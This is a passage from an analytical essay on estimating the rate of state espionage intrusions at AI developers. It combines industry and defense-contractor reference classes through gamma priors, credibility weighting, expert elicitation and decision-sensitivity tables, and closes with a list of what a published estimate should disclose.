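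Some spying is also opportunistic. In the 2025 DBIR, 70% of espionage breaches began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability. A group that scans the internet for a particular flaw will get into whichever firms haven't fixed it. In the 2026 edition, organisations took a median of 43 days to fix the critical vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit. A developer that fixed them within a week would avoid many of these break-ins, however valuable its secrets were.

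A few heavily targeted firms can also raise a sector's average. In an essay in the 2026 DBIR, the head of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency describes a campaign against the country's telephone companies, which belong to the information sector, that took more than 100 government specialists to counter. Suppose a sector has 20 telephone companies with 0.5 espionage breaches a year each and 980 other firms with 0.002 each. The sector's average would be about 0.012. A developer with 0.01 a year would have five times the rate of the other 980 firms but would still be below the average.

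The developers' own record couldn't settle the question even if every intrusion had become known. At 0.012 state intrusions per firm-year, the five leading developers would have had a 79% chance of no intrusions in their 20 firm-years.

The assumption is safer when the lower bound is small. With the illustrative 0.00018 for information firms, it fails only if spies break into a developer less often than once in 5,700 years, which is hard to believe of any company that governments want to steal from. With the contractors' 0.18, it fails if spies break in less often than once in 5.6 years, which a well-defended developer might achieve.

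## Combine several reference classes into one prior

An analyst can combine the information sector and defense contractors into one estimate. In the example below, combining them gives about 0.035 state intrusions per firm-year at an AI developer if every intrusion becomes known, and about 0.23 if only one in ten does. The assumed share of intrusions that become known can affect the estimate more than the choice of class or the developers' own record does.

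### Why a prior is easier to defend than a bound

A prior is a probability distribution for an unknown rate, set before considering the firm's own record. A lower bound fails if the true rate is below it, but a prior can be centered too high or too low and still be useful if it is wide enough to allow for the error. If an analyst gives 90% ranges for many rates, about nine in ten should contain the true value. New data can also correct a prior.

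The espionage share is therefore more useful for a prior than for a bound. For the information sector, multiplying the Cyentia Institute's incident rate by Verizon's espionage share gave 0.012, 0.032 or 0.014 events per firm-year, depending on the edition. None of these is a safe lower bound, but their average of about 0.02 is a reasonable center for a prior. The prior should be much wider than the range of the three figures, because all three could share recording errors and a typical information firm differs from an AI developer.

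### How a gamma prior works

Analysts often describe an unknown rate with a gamma distribution, which covers all positive values and has two parameters, a and b. We can think of a as the number of events already seen and b as the number of firm-years observed. The mean is a/b and the standard deviation is (√a)/b. A larger b makes the prior narrower and harder for new data to move, so b is the prior's weight in firm-years.

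The gamma distribution is convenient because updating it takes only addition. It gives a rate r a probability density proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br). If events are independent, the chance of k events in T firm-years is proportional to r^k × e^(−rT). Multiplying the two gives r^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+T)r), which is another gamma distribution with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The updated mean is

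(a + events) / (b + firm-years).

Nuclear engineers use the same method for rare failures. Course slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, give a prior for how often a reactor loses power from the grid, with a = 1.58 and b = 43.96 reactor-years, so the mean is 0.036 a year. The example record has one event in 9.2 years, or 0.109 a year. Combining the two gives (1.58 + 1)/(43.96 + 9.2), or 0.049 a year. This is closer to the prior because the prior counts for almost five times as many years as the record.

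There is some evidence that this kind of model suits breaches. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the number of large hacking breaches per half-year varied more than it would at a fixed rate, and that a negative binomial distribution described the counts well. Counts of independent events follow that distribution when their rate follows a gamma distribution. But the study covered variation over time across all organisations, so it provides little evidence of how much rates differ between firms.

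### Two classes and one intrusion

The sector-based prior has a mean of 0.02 and a weight of 10 firm-years, so a = 0.2 and b = 10. The contractor-based prior has the same weight and a mean of 0.25, the rate from the Senate inquiry, so a = 2.5 and b = 10. The inquiry covered about 80 firm-years, but we count them as only 10 because companies that moved military supplies in 2012 are an imperfect guide to AI developers.

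Both priors are wide. The contractor-based prior gives a 95% chance that the rate is between 0.04 and 0.64. The sector-based prior gives a 43% chance that the rate is below 0.001, or one intrusion in 1,000 firm-years, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.10. Many analysts would find a 43% chance of almost no intrusions implausible. Raising the weight to 50 firm-years would lower that chance to 5%, but it would also lower the chance of a rate above 0.10 to less than 1%. A gamma prior with a mean of 0.02 can't make near-zero rates unlikely without also making rates above 0.10 very unlikely.

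The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) similarly warns that a prior meant to express ignorance may favor values we know to be unlikely, and that this can have a large effect when data are scarce.

Now suppose there has been one state intrusion in 40 firm-years, which is the count for the broad list of AI developers if we include the intrusion into Microsoft's email. The sector-based estimate becomes 1.2/50, or 0.024, and the contractor-based estimate becomes 3.5/50, or 0.07.

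To combine them, we give the two classes equal initial weight and then see how well each prior predicted the record. Under a gamma prior, the chance of exactly one event in T firm-years is

a × (b/(b + T))^a × T/(b + T).

This is 0.2 × 0.2^0.2 × 0.8, or 11.6%, for the sector-based prior, and 2.5 × 0.2^2.5 × 0.8, or 3.6%, for the contractor-based one. The sector's share of the total is 11.6/(11.6 + 3.6), so the classes now have weights of about 76% and 24%. The combined mean is 0.76 × 0.024 + 0.24 × 0.07, or about 0.035.

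### When most intrusions stay hidden

If only one in ten intrusions becomes known, 40 firm-years of records are equivalent to only four firm-years of complete records, so we can repeat the calculation with T = 4.

| | Every intrusion becomes known | One in ten becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Effective firm-years | 40 | 4 |
| Sector-based estimate | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Contractor-based estimate | 0.070 | 0.25 |
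| Chance of one known intrusion, sector-based prior | 11.6% | 5.3% |
| Chance of one known intrusion, contractor-based prior | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| Final weights, sector to contractors | 76 to 24 | 15 to 85 |
| Combined mean | 0.035 | 0.23 |

The combined estimate rises more than sixfold although the record is the same. One known intrusion in four effective firm-years is a rate of 0.25 per firm-year, the same rate the contractor-based prior predicts.

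The next table shows the combined mean for different numbers of known intrusions in the same 40 firm-years.

| Share of intrusions that become known | No known intrusion | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.066 |
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.078 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.066 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Finding no intrusions when 10% are detected gives the same estimate as finding two when all are detected. So two analysts could disagree more because of their assumptions about secrecy than because one had found two more intrusions. Nobody has measured the detection rate, so an analyst should treat it as one of the main inputs.

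#### Correct the borrowed rate too

The sector's rate of 0.02 also comes from recorded cases. If spies at information firms are as well hidden as spies at AI developers, and only one in ten intrusions becomes known, the true sector rate is 0.2. Adjusting the developers' record but not the sector's rate would mix a true rate with a recorded one.

If the sector-based prior has a mean of 0.2, it gives an estimate of 0.21 instead of 0.086. The combined estimate stays at about 0.23 because the two classes now give nearly the same estimate. The contractors' rate probably needs a smaller correction because the Senate committee both surveyed firms and searched government files, though it must have missed some intrusions too.

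#### Allow for late reports

The share of intrusions that are known also depends on how long ago they happened. Actuaries estimate how many events have happened but not yet been reported, and *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) applies this idea to breaches in several American states before comparing the states' trends. The correction requires many cases with a date for both the breach and the report, and AI developers have too few of them.

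An analyst can still try a plausible pattern. Suppose 40% of the intrusions from the first year are now known, along with 30% from the second, 20% from the third and 10% from the fourth. Ten developers would then have 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 effective firm-years, and one known intrusion would give a combined mean of 0.14.

### Setting the weights with data

The example assumes that each prior carries as much weight as 10 firm-years of data, and that the classes start out equally likely to be the better guide. Insurers, medical researchers and statisticians have methods that replace some of these assumptions with data.

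#### Credibility and partial pooling

Banks have a similar problem with rare and expensive losses, such as major frauds. Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory*, point out that practitioners often average a bank's own rate with an industry rate using a weight that an expert picks. They propose credibility theory, which insurers have used for decades to calculate the weight. In its simplest form,

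estimate = z × own rate + (1 − z) × class rate, where z = T/(T + m/v).

Here m is the average rate in the class and v is the variance of its members' true rates. The more those rates differ, the larger v is and the more the estimate depends on the firm's own record rather than the class average.

For a gamma prior, m/v equals b, so this is the update formula in another form. With 40 firm-years of data and a prior worth 10 firm-years, z is 80%. The contractor-based estimate is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.07, as before. If we know how much the firms in a class differ, we can calculate b instead of guessing it.

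The Senate inquiry suggests that 10 firm-years is too high a value of b for the contractors. Eleven of the 20 intrusions hit at most three firms. Even if the other nine each hit a different firm, the variance in the number of intrusions per firm would be at least 0.57. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.25, so real differences between firms account for at least 0.32. This makes b at most 0.25/0.32, or about 0.8 firm-years. Using 0.8 instead of 10 lowers the contractor-based estimate from 0.07 to 0.03. The true b may be above this limit, because the committee examined some firms more closely than others, which exaggerates the differences between them.

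Hierarchical models extend this approach to several levels by treating each firm's rate as a draw from its class and each class's average as a draw from a wider population. This produces partial pooling, a compromise between estimating each group separately and using one estimate for all of them. *A Bayesian workflow for securitizing casualty insurance risk* (2024) notes that the mathematics is identical to a common form of credibility weighting.

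*Insurance pricing with hierarchically structured data* (2022) groups workers' compensation data at two levels, with branches inside industries. A similar model could estimate the breach rate for software publishers by borrowing data from the information sector, and the rate for the information sector by borrowing data from all firms. Medical researchers also use partial pooling. The FDA describes a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide in which a hierarchical model helped estimate the drug's effect in each of four regions.

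The Cyentia Institute's incident model uses random effects, so it is also a form of partial pooling. But the 2025 edition of IRIS gives only the chance of at least one incident in a year, which isn't enough to calculate both a and b. Earlier editions also gave the chance of at least two, three or five incidents, and any two of these probabilities would be enough. For example, an 8.4% chance of at least one incident and a 1.5% chance (an invented figure) of at least two would imply a prior worth about 2.7 firm-years. That prior would still describe incidents of all kinds, which are mostly crimes.

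A pooled estimate for state intrusions would require intrusion counts for many individual firms across several classes, including firms with none, all using the same definition of an intrusion. No public dataset has this. Splitting firms by both size and sector would require even more data. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) suggests that the effects of sector and size may be mixed together, but it had too little data to separate them, even for ordinary breaches of personal data.

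#### Robust priors from clinical trials

Medical researchers sometimes use patients from earlier trials to supplement a new trial's control group, the patients who don't get the treatment being tested. This can mislead them if the earlier patients differed from the new ones. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes a remedy from Schmidli and colleagues, who mix a historical prior, based on the old data, with a vague one. The researchers set the vague prior's weight in advance to the probability that the old and new data conflict. Weight then shifts toward the historical prior if the new results agree with the old data, and toward the vague prior if they don't.

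There is no standard weight for the vague part of the prior. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* uses 50% in an example about a rare brain disease. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* reports that the weight is difficult to set because it depends on how relevant the investigators think the old data are.

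Unlike a hierarchical model, a robust prior needs no data on differences between firms, so an analyst can use one for AI developers now. Our blend of two classes has the same structure. We can add a vague third prior with a mean of 0.5, a weight of one firm-year and an initial share of 20%, and split the remaining 80% equally between the two classes. The combined mean stays at 0.035 if every intrusion becomes known, and rises from 0.23 to 0.24 if one in ten does. The vague prior would matter more if a future record fit neither class.

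#### Model selection

Cheng (2009) recommends using model selection scores, such as the Akaike information criterion, to choose a class. This criterion equals twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the logarithm of the data's probability under the model, and lower scores are better.

We can apply this to the example by treating each class as a model with a fixed rate. Neither rate comes from the developers' record, so there are no fitted parameters and we only need to compare how probable the record is under each rate. At the sector's rate of 0.02 per firm-year, we expect 0.8 intrusions in 40 firm-years, and the chance of exactly one is 36%. At the contractors' rate of 0.25, we expect ten, and the chance of exactly one is 0.045%. The record is therefore almost 800 times as likely under the sector's rate. If only one in ten intrusions becomes known, the record is 5 times as likely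 under the contractors' rate.

We therefore can't settle the choice of class from the score until we know the detection rate. The score also overstates the evidence for the sector, because it treats each class average as the exact rate for an AI developer. With the gamma priors, which allow for error in the averages, the same record favored the sector by only about 3 to 1.

In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), the mathematician James Franklin instead proposes finding the features correlated with the outcome and using the class of cases that share all of them. For breaches, this would require a database that covered firms with and without state intrusions and recorded features such as size, secrets and government contracts. Even then, the ideal class might contain only the AI developers themselves.

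Franklin thinks nobody has solved the problem of combining wider classes in that situation. If the classes' estimates conflict, he thinks any combination is unreliable, even if it happens to be correct. This is a good reason not to publish the combined 0.035 without the separate estimates of 0.024 and 0.07.

### Asking experts instead

An analyst could also ask experts for the rate, either instead of using reference classes or in addition to them. Experts may know about a developer's defenses, or about intrusions that never became public. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) calls expert scenario analysis very subjective on its own but powerful when combined with data on losses.

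Experts in AI and cybersecurity have disagreed widely in studies of this kind. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour online workshop in which experts estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. The experts made an estimate for each of five hacking tasks, assuming that task was the hardest the model could solve. They first worked alone, then discussed their estimates in a small group and revised them. The organisers averaged the final answers without requiring a consensus.

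Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The organisers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The others' estimates still varied widely, although everyone had the same materials and the same baseline probability of 25%. If experts can misread a question about one step of an attack, they could easily misread one about "breaches" that doesn't say whether a foothold counts.

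SaferAI's later study with nine experts found much more disagreement about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. A rate per firm-year has no upper limit, so it may be better to ask for the chance of at least one intrusion in a year and convert the answer to a rate. Murray and colleagues also found that experts differed greatly in how confident they were, and advised against using the study's exact numbers for decisions. Neither study measured accuracy, because the experts were estimating the effects of hypothetical AI capabilities and there were no outcomes to check their answers against.

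#### Adding experts to the prior

Expert opinion can also supplement the other data. In *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007) build a gamma prior from industry data, then update it with a bank's own losses and with experts' guesses. Their model treats each guess as a random value centered on the true rate and gives the guesses more weight when they vary less.

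We can combine the contractor-based estimate of 0.07 with guesses from four experts. If their guesses average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the estimate falls to 0.04. If the standard deviation is only 0.01, the estimate falls to about 0.025, because closer agreement gives the experts' average more weight.

That is reasonable only if the experts are unbiased and independent. The model also assumes that they don't base their opinions on the bank's own losses, which would then count twice. Experts on AI security often read the same reports about the same few incidents, so they may agree for that reason. Lambrigger and colleagues say that only a regulator with an overview of the whole market might notice a bias in one bank's experts. For AI developers, the closest equivalent may be an intelligence agency that sees intrusions at many firms.

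Experts are probably most useful for the inputs that no dataset provides, especially the detection rate. They could also judge how many firm-years of evidence each class should count as. Asking them for the final rate as well would make it hard to tell how much of that estimate came from data.

### Check whether the decision changes

The precise rate matters only if it affects a decision. Suppose a developer is considering a security program that costs $20 million a year and would halve the number of state intrusions, each of which costs $500 million. The program saves $250 million times the yearly rate of intrusions without it, so it pays for itself if that rate is above 0.08 a year.

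The table changes one assumption of the worked example at a time. Each change appears under both detection rates.

| Assumption changed | Every intrusion becomes known | One in ten becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.23 |
| Sector class alone | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Contractor class alone | 0.070 | 0.25 |
| Sector mean of 0.012, from the 2024 DBIR | 0.037 | 0.23 |
| Sector mean of 0.032, from the 2025 DBIR | 0.035 | 0.22 |
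| Initial weights of 90% for the sector and 10% for contractors | 0.026 | 0.15 |
| Contractor-based prior worth 0.8 firm-years | 0.026 | 0.20 |
| Narrow list of developers, with no intrusion in 20 firm-years | 0.012 | 0.093 |

Every estimate in the middle column is below 0.08, and every estimate in the last column is above it. Whichever row the developer uses, it should therefore buy the program if one in ten intrusions becomes known, but not if all of them do. With the other assumptions unchanged, the decision switches when slightly less than half of intrusions become known. Better evidence on the share of intrusions that become known would help this developer more than a better reference class.

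The choice of DBIR edition changes the sector's mean almost threefold but has very little effect on the combined estimate. A lower sector mean makes one intrusion less likely under the sector's rate, which shifts weight to the contractors and offsets the lower estimate for the sector. If an analyst used only the sector's rate, without the contractors or the developers' record, the estimate would change by the full amount.

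For other programs, the decision may be the same under every assumption in the table. A program that breaks even at 0.01 intrusions a year would be worth buying under all of them, and one that needs 0.3 a year to break even would not be worth buying under any. In either case, the developer doesn't have to resolve the disagreement about classes or detection.

These checks compare only average costs. A developer that also wants protection against a small chance of a disastrous theft should look at the whole distribution of possible rates, because two priors with the same mean can give very different chances of a high rate.

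### What a published estimate should disclose

The FDA's guidance for drug companies that want to borrow old data would also suit breach estimates. The agency asks companies to specify and justify a prior before the trial, and adds that it can help to decide how to borrow from earlier trials before seeing those trials' results. A breach analyst can similarly choose the reference classes and their weights before calculating any rates. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* lists other details that belong in a trial's plan, including support for any borrowing of outside information.

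Someone who publishes a breach rate for AI developers should disclose:

- the event counted, such as a foothold, a copy of internal data or a theft of weights
- the list of developers, the period and the date of the last search for incidents
- every reference class considered, including rejected ones, with the edition of each dataset
- the values of a and b for each class, its initial weight and the reasons for them
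- the assumed detection rate for the developers and for each class
- the estimate from each class alone, next to the combined one
- the number of experts consulted, the exact question, the spread of their answers and any answers left out
- the detection rate at which the recommended decision would change
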